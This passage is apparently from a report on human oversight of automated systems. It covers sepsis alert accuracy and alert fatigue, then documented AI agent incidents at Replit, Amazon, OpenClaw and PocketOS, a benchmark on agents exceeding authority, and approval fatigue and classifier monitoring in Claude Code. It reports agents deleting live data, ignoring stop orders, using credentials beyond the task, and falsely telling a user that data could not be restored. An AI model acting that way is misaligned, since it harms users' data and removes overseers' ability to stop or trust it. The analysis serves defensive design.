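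A minimum ratio of helpers to cars would be a poor measure of safety, though it would be easy to write into a rule. In the queue example, the same fleet with ten helpers copes on a normal day but can't keep up during a power cut. Waymo argues that its cars need less help per mile each year, which is a fair objection to fixing a number. A regulator could instead require each company to show what happens when most of its cars request help within the same few minutes: how long the last car waits, where it waits, and whether a fire crew can still reach someone by phone. The test would become harder as fleets grow, and Claims Journal has carried reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars.

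## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent more requests than people could answer. Software that warns hospital staff about sepsis can overload them even on an ordinary day, because most of its alerts are false alarms. Staff usually have hours rather than seconds to respond, but they have to work out which alerts to spend that time on.

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. It contributed to about 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021, nearly a third of the total, according to *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026). Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) links each hour of delay to a 4 percent increase in mortality. If 14 in every 100 patients die with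 prompt treatment, a three-hour delay would raise that to nearly 16. But the early signs are easy to misread because fever and a fast heartbeat are also common in other illnesses, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

A prediction system can check every patient's record every few minutes, which no nurse has time to do. But it needs staff to measure and record vital signs, order blood tests and treat the patient. These are hard dependencies, because the system cannot do these tasks itself. An emergency doctor at a hospital with such a system said that it "can't help you with what it can't see". The staff's dependence on the software is soft, since they can recognise sepsis without it but may do so sooner with it.

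### The 2021 evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model updated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan compared those scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019.

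Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7 percent. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18 percent. It caught only 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, a sensitivity (the share of real cases that a test catches) of 33 percent.

Staff were already treating many of the 843 patients. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so the alert might have made a difference for about one in 38 flagged patients.

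Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The Michigan team considered that definition imprecise and not useful to patients.

Another explanation is that the model partly detected the doctors' own suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, reports that the model's success rate fell from 87 percent to 63 percent on data recorded before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent on data recorded before anyone ordered a blood culture. An alert that arrives after a doctor already suspects sepsis creates more work and provides no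 new information.

### How many alerts are right

Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are right from three of the Michigan figures:

share of alerts that are right = (share of patients with sepsis × sensitivity) ÷ share of patients flagged

= (0.07 × 0.33) ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.13

Of the 6,971 patients flagged, 843 had sepsis, which matches the published figure of 12 percent. About seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis.

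The model produced this many false alarms mostly because so many patients did not have sepsis. It flagged 17 percent of the almost 36,000 patients without sepsis, which led to more than 6,000 false alarms. Even if it had caught 82 percent of sepsis cases instead of 33 percent, with the same rate of false alarms, only about a quarter of its alerts would have been right. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had a similar problem, with many friendly aircraft and very few enemy missiles.

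### Alert fatigue

During the Michigan study, the model flagged about 22 hospitalisations a day, 19 of them without sepsis. If a clinician needed ten minutes to check each one, false alarms would take up more than three hours a day. About once every two days, an alert would point to a patient whose antibiotics were late.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts because so many have been useless. A nurse who dismisses every alert unread will be right seven times out of eight and will have more time for patients who are visibly ill. This is dangerous because staff dismiss correct alerts as quickly as the others. Alert fatigue is roughly the opposite of automation bias, but people can learn either from experience with a machine.

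At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to the same commentary, which attributes this to the workload as well as the model. Repeated alerts make the problem worse. A doctor at another hospital called an older, rule-based alert "irritating" because it prompted for the same blood test every time they opened the chart, even after they had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

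### How TREWS asked clinicians for an answer

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. Five hospitals in Maryland and Washington, D.C. introduced it, starting with one emergency department in November 2017. An alert worked as follows:

1. An icon appeared beside the patient's name in the electronic record. No pop-up or pager message interrupted the clinician.
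2. A nurse could check the patient first and pass the alert on to a doctor.
3. The doctor, or another clinician with authority to treat, opened a page that showed the measurements behind the alert.
4. The page asked for a judgement. The clinician could confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrived.
5. The clinician could order treatment from the same page, and colleagues could see what was still outstanding.

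*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89 percent of the 31,591 alerts at these hospitals, 53 percent within an hour and 73 percent within three hours. It also reports that for most earlier systems, users responded to between 6 and 45 percent of alerts, or the hospital needed dedicated staff to handle them.

Staff kept responding to TREWS even though most of its alerts were wrong. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. The share works out to about a quarter if later review of the records decides who had sepsis, because 2.1 percent of patients had it and TREWS flagged 82 percent of them, but 6.7 percent of all patients. Accuracy probably still mattered, since staff were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had received many in the past day. But a quiet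 icon and a quick way to answer may have made the false alarms easier to tolerate.

### The difference in deaths

A second 2022 study looked at 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), a review, reports that patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients, after adjustment for differences between the groups. That is a relative reduction of 18.7 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 9 to 27 percent.

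This doesn't prove that prompt confirmation saved lives, because nobody assigned patients to prompt or late confirmation at random. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and they were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient lacked typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. Such patients may be more likely to die however clinicians respond to the alert.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with typical sepsis, of whom 12 percent die, and 1,000 with confusing symptoms, of whom 20 percent die. The alerts have no effect on anyone. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 percent of the typical cases and 50 percent of the confusing ones.

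| | Typical | Confusing | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 800 | 500 | 196 | 15.1% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 200 | 500 | 124 | 17.7% |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, although it had no effect. The researchers could adjust for recorded differences, such as age and test results, but not for everything a doctor sees at the bedside or for how busy the ward was. A doctor who had already recognised sepsis would confirm the alert quickly, in which case the lower death rate would be due to the doctor's own judgement rather than the alert.

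Bayesian Health, which sells the technology, states the finding more strongly. In its announcement, published by Health IT Outcomes as *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* (May 2026), the company says patients are 18 percent less likely to die when clinicians act on its alerts in time. That is accurate as a comparison of two groups, but a hospital manager could easily read it as a promise.

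### What clinicians valued

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital. Their answers help explain why staff kept responding.

The clinicians wanted to be able to check an alert at the bedside, so after early feedback the developers made TREWS at this hospital wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. This left less time to act, but an early warning is of little use if the doctor examines the patient, finds nothing wrong and dismisses it. After several such alerts, the doctor might also distrust the next one.

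Control over the decision also mattered. The doctors regarded diagnosis as their responsibility and said they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with TREWS. They described the system as a "second pair of eyes" that reduced how much they had to keep in mind. Emergency staff also used it to decide whom to see next, and nurses could start some of the work before a doctor arrived.

Explanations of how the model worked mattered less than the researchers had expected. Observability in this case had more to do with seeing the patient's condition than with understanding the algorithm. TREWS marked the most important measurements with a star, but busy clinicians had little time to explore such features. Some wrongly believed that the system just checked whether readings had passed fixed limits. Clinicians had learned to predict its behaviour by watching it with different patients, talking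 to colleagues and questioning the developers, who attended staff meetings.

The clinicians also had worries. One had seen colleagues defer to a tool and stop assessing patients themselves. Others feared that regulators would use such systems to impose treatment even when the doctor disagreed.

Twenty interviews at one hospital can show what users liked, but not which features changed their behaviour. The interviewers belonged to the research team, and Suchi Saria, a co-author, founded Bayesian Health. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* goes further and says that involving clinicians in the design was probably a major reason TREWS did better than Epic's model. It acknowledges that the two also differed in training data, definition of sepsis and hospital support.

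### Trials that compared alerts with no alerts

The best evidence that an alert can reduce deaths comes from SCREEN, a trial of a much simpler system in five Saudi hospitals. The system used a rule called qSOFA, which checks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes how the researchers divided 45 wards into nine groups of five. At first the software produced alerts on every ward but hid them from staff. Every two months, the researchers made the alerts visible in another group, in random order, until all the wards had them.

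Visible alerts went to the bedside nurse, the nurse in charge and the medical team. The bedside nurse and a doctor both had to acknowledge them. Significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were visible, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024).

Because the rule was so crude, much of the benefit may have come from making a nurse and a doctor look at the same patient and talk. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, a summary of the trial, also suggests that communication after an alert may have improved care. But SCREEN compared the full intervention with no visible alert, so it cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the required acknowledgement. To separate them, a trial would have to send the same alerts to two groups of wards and require acknowledgement in only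 one group.

The alerts may also have done harm. The summary mentions possible overuse of antibiotics, more kidney replacement therapy and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that can spread when antibiotics kill competing bacteria. If doctors treat patients just to be safe, false alarms can harm those patients as well as waste staff time.

Other results are mixed. Earlier randomised trials of real-time alerts for deteriorating ward patients found no significant difference in outcomes. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with alerts, but no significant difference in admissions to intensive care. In studies that compare a hospital before and after it installs an alert, some of the apparent benefit may come from new training or extra staff introduced at the same time.

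*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes two randomised emergency-department trials that measured speed of treatment:

- In one, with 598 sepsis patients, the system flagged the patient in the record and also notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital.
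- In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 percent, but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

The Thai hospital already gave the drug quickly, so it had little time left to save. In the other trial, the message also reached a pharmacist who could help get the drug to the patient, although again the researchers did not test the pharmacist's effect separately.

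Some hospitals now let software call for help directly. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert for general deterioration that automatically called the hospital's rapid response team. Mortality was lower with the alert, and the team received more calls. Calling automatically removes the delay while a busy nurse decides whether to call, but the team has to deal with the false alarms. The study found an association, so it doesn't show how much of the difference in mortality the automatic calls caused.

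### Where the systems stand in 2026

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. They set the alert thresholds so that each version caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases, then compared the false alarms.

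| Model and setting | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 33% | 12% |
| Epic version 1, four health systems, 2023–25 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Epic version 2, four health systems, 2023–25 | 60% | 13–26% |
| TREWS, five hospitals, 2018–20 | 82% | about 25% |

The studies defined sepsis differently, so small differences between rows mean little, but version 2 was clearly better than version 1 at all four health systems. Version 2's 60 percent detection rate excludes some of the hardest cases. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and at Michigan 30 percent of sepsis cases met the criteria before one was available. Counting those cases as missed lowers the share it caught there to about 42 percent.

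Staff still had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts on the same patient for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the rest more accurate. Wong and colleagues suggest that a nurse or a short team meeting could sort the real cases from the false alarms.

That sorting has to be quick. Correct alerts from version 2 typically came 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered a test or antibiotic at Michigan, but only 1.4 hours before at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If staff at Emory took as long to respond as those who used TREWS, nearly half of the alerts would still be unanswered after an hour, when most of the 1.4-hour lead would be gone.

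Epic told the researchers that 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1. The study did not measure whether version 2 saves lives.

The FDA (2026), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis device on 30 April 2026. The company calls it the first continuous sepsis monitor to be cleared. The device displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High", which clinicians must not use alone to decide that a patient has sepsis or is likely to develop it. That condition leaves the decision to clinicians, but it does not require the hospital to give anyone enough time to examine the patient.

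The FDA based the clearance on the device's similarity to an existing product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, which calculates a single score for patients doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Monitoring every patient, including those nobody suspects of having it, creates more opportunities for false alarms. A health system that buys the device could measure its effect on deaths by making the flags visible one ward at a time, in random order, as the Saudi hospitals did.

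## Software agents that deleted data or ignored orders to stop

A sepsis alert only gives advice, so a nurse who receives a false one loses a few minutes. Agents built on language models edit code, move emails and delete databases themselves, often within seconds and with somebody else's passwords. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions.

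Four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 had different weak points. At Replit, an order to freeze all changes was only a written instruction. At Amazon, an agent worked with an engineer's permissions. An OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails while its user told it to stop. At PocketOS, a single command deleted a live database and the backups the company relied on.

### How a software agent carries out a command

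Most of these agents work in a loop:

1. A program gives the language model a long text that contains general rules, the user's instructions and the results of earlier steps.
2. The model replies with a command, such as a search of an inbox or the deletion of a file.
3. The program runs the command with whatever passwords and permissions it has.
4. The program adds the result to the text and starts again, until the model reports that it has finished or something stops the program.

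An instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything" enters at step 1 and works only if the model gives it enough weight at step 2. An enforced limit works at step 3, where the system that receives the command refuses it regardless of what the model has read. An agent can skip an approval step if it has only been told to ask, but not if the program holds the command until a person approves it.

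### Replit: a freeze that existed only in words

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want and an agent writes the code. Lemkin delegated the programming, but the agent could also reach the live data, because Replit used one database for both testing and the working app. SaaStr admits it had never expected this.

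Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin found out afterwards and could not intervene, because nothing in the platform made the agent wait. SaaStr says enforcing a freeze there was impossible.

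The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. SaaStr notes that the agent had answered without access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he learned to challenge such answers rather than rely on them.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which many headlines repeated. When someone asks a model why it did something, it generates a plausible explanation, which isn't a record of what caused the action. The public account of events comes mostly from Lemkin's posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

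Masad announced separate databases for testing and live use, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases would have prevented this loss. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app uses the live database, while the editor where the agent works keeps using the test one. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode is a real freeze. A real freeze would require the platform to refuse every change, from any source, until a person lifted it.

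### Kiro: an agent with an engineer's permissions

In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gave the company's coding agent Kiro a problem to fix. An outage of about 13 hours followed. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes an unnamed Financial Times source who said the engineers let the agent work "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

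According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems. The service that failed was in mainland China. Its users had never dealt with the agent, so they could not foresee the change or object to it, but the engineers could have intervened beforehand. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that Amazon said Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

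Amazon disputes that the agent was to blame. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It also calls the Financial Times' report of a second incident entirely false. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder thinks the timing of these safeguards fits poorly with the claim that users were simply at fault.

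A correctly configured role would have stopped the agent, as Amazon says, but the agent may still have made a difference. An engineer with a broad role normally uses only a small part of it and knows which systems other people depend on. An agent given the same role has the same access but less of that restraint. The real dispute is whether an engineer would have made the same change by hand, and nothing either side has published settles it. Peer review is a sensible remedy in either case, because it can stop bad changes by both people and agents.

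### OpenClaw: orders to stop that had no effect

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to sort a small test inbox. It worked well for weeks. In February 2026 she pointed it at her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so.

The real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue believes the summary left out her instruction. The agent then began moving hundreds of emails to the archive or the trash.

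Yue could see the commands on her phone as they ran. The screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows what she wrote:

- 6:00 p.m.: she asked what was going on.
- 6:01: "Do not do that".
- 6:02: "Stop don't do anything".
- 6:03: "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent carried on until Yue ran to the computer that hosted it and shut down its processes. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, the agent was observable but not directable from her phone.

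According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, and it answered that it did and had violated it. Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the answer is poor evidence of what information the agent had earlier, though it seems to contradict her explanation. The agent then saved a "hard rule" to its memory that it must get approval first, but this was another written instruction, like the one that had just failed.

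Within days, OpenClaw expanded the list of phrases that halt the agent, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The additions include "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, "do not do that", and stop words in several other languages. Two of Yue's messages would now work. The phrase must stand alone, however, and the notes do not list "Stop don't do anything" among their examples. An agent that halted whenever a message contained "please stop" would be hard to use, but a frightened user should not have to guess the right wording.

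Archived emails stay in the account, and Gmail normally keeps trashed ones for 30 days, so Yue could probably recover most of them. Messages an agent has sent to other people can't be recovered this way. The Daily Star also mentions Chris Boyd, a software engineer whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted messages from his iMessage account.

### PocketOS: nine seconds and an unrelated password

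PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Crane, had a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, gives the fullest account of what happened.

The agent found that some login details did not match and chose to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. Deletion required a token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed every other action in the account, including deletion. The agent sent one command, and about nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups that Railway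 stored in the same volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy.

Nobody saw a request, and Railway's API did not ask for confirmation. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but that was too late. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

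*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, confirms most of this. The company's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent used an older interface that deleted data immediately. Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion made backups look unavailable on screen, but the data still existed, and Railway eventually recovered all of it. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The 48-hour delay now applies to both the website and the older interface.

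Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access could be limited. Crane says every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, down to a single project and environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the most access. Because web addresses belong to the live app, a token limited to the live environment could still have reached the live database unless it also restricted which operations it allowed. Crane asks for tokens that restrict operations in this way.

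Lemkin and Crane both believed for a while that they had lost everything, Lemkin because the agent told him so and Crane because the screen showed no recent backup. Someone who believes this may take drastic steps, such as overwriting a recoverable system with very old data.

### Why an instruction is weaker than an enforced limit

Crane calls the written rules "advisory, not enforcing". PocketOS's project settings had rules against destructive actions, which were part of the text that the model read. Such instructions can fail because compaction removes them, because the model misjudges whether they apply, or because another goal in the text outweighs them. Repeating them in capitals makes them more prominent but doesn't change how they work.

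Small failure rates also add up. If an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* at each opportunity, and the opportunities are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *n* opportunities is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An agent that obeys 99.9 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of at least one breach over 1,000 opportunities. If a database is set to block deletions from the agent's account, it will reject every attempt, no matter how many the agent makes.

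Enforced limits fail in other ways, mostly because people set them up badly. Amazon's role and PocketOS's token both allowed too much. A limit also has to cover every route, and Railway's 48-hour delay applied when people clicked on the website but not when a program sent the same order directly. Software bugs can also make limits fail. According to Crane, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025 in the mode meant to keep the agent from acting, after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands.

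Agents have particular trouble following permissions that change while they work. *CoSec* (2026), a test of agents in shared online communities, classified 795 security failures that followed a change in what an agent was allowed to do. In 30 percent, the agent carried on with earlier work that the change should have ended. In another 19 percent, it kept using a permission that someone had withdrawn. Canceling the agent's access token is safer than telling the agent that its permission has ended.

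### How often agents exceed their authority

Single incidents are weak evidence of how common the problem is. In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina measured it in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They started from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks across ten areas, such as travel, finance and health care. For each task they specified the instruction, what counted as finishing, and which actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there in the user's name.

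They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment deliberately had no access controls, so an agent that overstepped would succeed. A simulated user answered questions but never volunteered a warning. Another model judged the records, and its judgments on overstepping matched a human check in 97 of 100 runs.

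Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs, and the rate for individual combinations of model, effort and program ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent. Being good at the task did not help. Agents finished 92 percent of the tasks, and overstepping was about as common in finished runs as overall. Several other results bear on how to prevent it:

- More reasoning made almost no difference: 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort.
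- Agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when the action would do direct harm and 20.8 percent when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant.
- In matched tasks, ordinary pressures such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient rule led to more overstepping than planted malicious commands, 23.5 percent against 17.6. Defences against hackers would therefore miss much of the problem.
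- Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest.

The last result is the closest the study comes to a measure that helped, but it is an association. Zhang and colleagues did not assign some agents to ask and others not to, and the tasks or models that led to questions may also have led to caution. The agent asked the user something in 313 of the runs with overstepping, but in 214 of these it asked only after it had first overstepped, too late to prevent it. Counting those 214 runs as runs without questions would make asking look far better, with overstepping in about 5 percent of runs with questions and 25 percent of runs without. But that would bias the comparison in favor of asking, because an agent that oversteps immediately has had no time to ask.

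The researchers also ran 30 tasks three times each in every combination. If failures were independent, a failure rate of 19.2 percent would produce at least one failure in 47 percent of the sets of three runs. The actual figure was 24 percent, which suggests that a given agent tends to fail on the same tasks. The formula above therefore overstates the risk of repeating a familiar task. This pattern also means that an agent's weeks of good behaviour on one inbox are weak evidence of how it will behave on another, as Yue discovered.

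Each run was limited to five minutes and 35 steps, and the simulated user always replied, unlike real users. The test also removed an access control that would have blocked some of these actions in a well-run company. The 19.2 percent is best read as how often something other than the agent has to stop the action.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a November test of agents doing office work, examined what happens just before an agent oversteps. Nearly all the agents looked something up before acting, but in 33 percent of the runs where they lacked authority, they did harm before they had enough evidence to know they lacked it. OpenAI's Astra and Sol models, which read the relevant policy first in 93 percent of runs, did harm this early in only 7 and 10 percent. A program could stop an agent from changing anything until it has opened the policy, but this would not be enough for every model. The Doubao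 models from China decided correctly only 55 to 60 percent of the time even when they had the evidence.

### Controls that do not depend on the agent's obedience

The incidents point to five controls. None of them covers everything, as the last column shows.

| Control | Where it would have helped | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, expiring permissions | Kiro, PocketOS | Damage within the task itself |
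| Separate test and live systems | Replit, PocketOS | Work that has to use live data |
| Delayed deletion | Replit, PocketOS | Messages sent, data overwritten |
| Protected backups | Replit, PocketOS | Changes since the last copy |
| A stop control outside the conversation | OpenClaw | Actions that finish in seconds |

Permissions should limit what an agent can do as well as where it can do it. Yue's agent needed to read emails and write a list of suggestions. With read-only access, it would have done no harm even after losing her instruction. Once she had seen the list, she could have given it one hour's permission to archive emails. It would have helped PocketOS if Crane's token had expired after the web addresses were set up. The drawback is that tokens can expire in the middle of long tasks, and someone has to renew them.

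Separating test and live systems works only if their credentials are separate too. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent reached the live system with a token that worked in both. The simplest rule is never to store credentials for the live system where the agent can read them.

Delaying deletion gives people more time to intervene than reacting faster could. PocketOS had nine seconds, and the same command now leaves 48 hours. That can still be too short. If an agent deletes a database at five on a Friday afternoon and the office is closed until Monday, the data disappears on Sunday. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, but a company whose system sits idle at weekends might not. The delay should therefore be longer than the longest period in which nobody is looking, and the agent's account must not be able to shorten it.

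Backups need the same protection. They should be stored separately, under a password the agent does not have, and someone should practise restoring them before they are needed. Restoring an earlier state can also lose newer data. According to Replit's guide to undoing changes, a Replit checkpoint (an earlier saved state) includes the database and the conversation with the agent as well as the code. Going back to one in a live shop would therefore erase any orders placed since then.

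Yue sent her orders to stop in the same conversation as her requests, and the program did not process them as orders to halt. A stop button on the phone should end the program directly, without relying on the model to comply. It should also cancel the agent's tokens, because otherwise the agent could resume if another program restarted it. The user then needs a list of what the agent has already done and a way to undo it, since stopping halfway can create new problems, such as leaving half the files in a new folder.

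### How carefully people approve requests

An alternative is to make the agent ask before each step, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long did by default. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In March the figure was 93 percent, according to Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026).

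Even careful reviewers would have a high approval rate, because most requests are for safe, routine commands. A better test is whether people block the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's comparison, as Hyrax summarises it, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and it closely resembles alert fatigue among hospital staff.

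People behave differently when the agent presents a plan for the whole task, and reject 39 percent of plans. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A plan describes the agent's goal, whereas a single request may show only a line of code with a long identification number. An approval step at PocketOS might have failed for this reason, because "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?" looks harmless to someone who thinks the agent is tidying up a test system. "Delete the live database, last used 4 seconds ago?" would have made the danger clear.

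Anthropic responded by having a second model, a classifier, check each command in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, and its performance did not decline during a session. If it blocks three commands in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but the gap between 14 and 89 percent is too large to dismiss. Anthropic also reports that business users of the new mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, but this figure compares people who chose the mode with people who did not.

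The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through. If a person also reviewed everything it passed and caught 13.6 percent of those dangerous commands, that would stop 16 more and leave 100. Almost one dangerous command in ten would still run after both checks, so undo controls remain necessary however good the checking is.

### How people supervise long runs

As users gain experience, they require approval less often and interrupt more. According to an early 2026 Anthropic study summarised by jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions do so in over 40 percent. The interruption rate rises from 5 to about 9 percent over a similar range of experience. Experienced users seem to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, instead of checking each step in advance.

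That works when there is time to step in. Half of the agent's uninterrupted stretches last 45 seconds or less, but the very longest grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary, which leaves little attention for any one of them. The engineer goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams, which is a good rule of thumb because colleagues cannot undo a mistake they do not know about.

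### What approval steps cost and what they protect

In a made-up example, an agent sends a person 200 requests a day, and one in 1,000 would do serious damage. Over 250 working days, that is 50 dangerous requests. At 10 seconds per request, the person spends 33 minutes a day reviewing them, or about 139 hours a year. If the person stops dangerous requests at the 13.6 percent rate from Anthropic's test, they stop about 7 and approve about 43.

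If enforced limits and undo controls made 190 of the 200 daily requests safe enough to run without asking, the person could spend a full minute on each of the remaining 10 and still need less than a third of the original time. Nobody has shown how many dangerous requests people would catch then. The testers' 17 percent early in their sessions suggests that reducing the number of requests will not be enough by itself. The requests would also have to state plainly what will happen and whether anyone can reverse it.

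Limiting an agent's access also takes work. Anthropic describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent from everything else, as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs. Someone in a hurry may skip that work and give the agent a broad token instead. That may be reasonable for a prototype with no real data, but for a live database, the hour it takes to set up a narrow token is small compared with a Saturday spent reconstructing bookings from emails.

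Requiring a person's approval is worth the effort mainly for actions that nobody can undo and that the person can judge from what is on the screen, such as making a payment, sending a message to a customer or permanently deleting data. Asking also delays the agent, and the designers of Electric Elves tried to calculate when the wait was worthwhile.

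## Electric Elves: when an agent should decide, ask or wait

An agent that stops to ask a person may keep other people waiting. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California ran into this problem after its members began using Electric Elves, a system of software agents that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered people to give talks. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* how the system first failed and how they rebuilt it.

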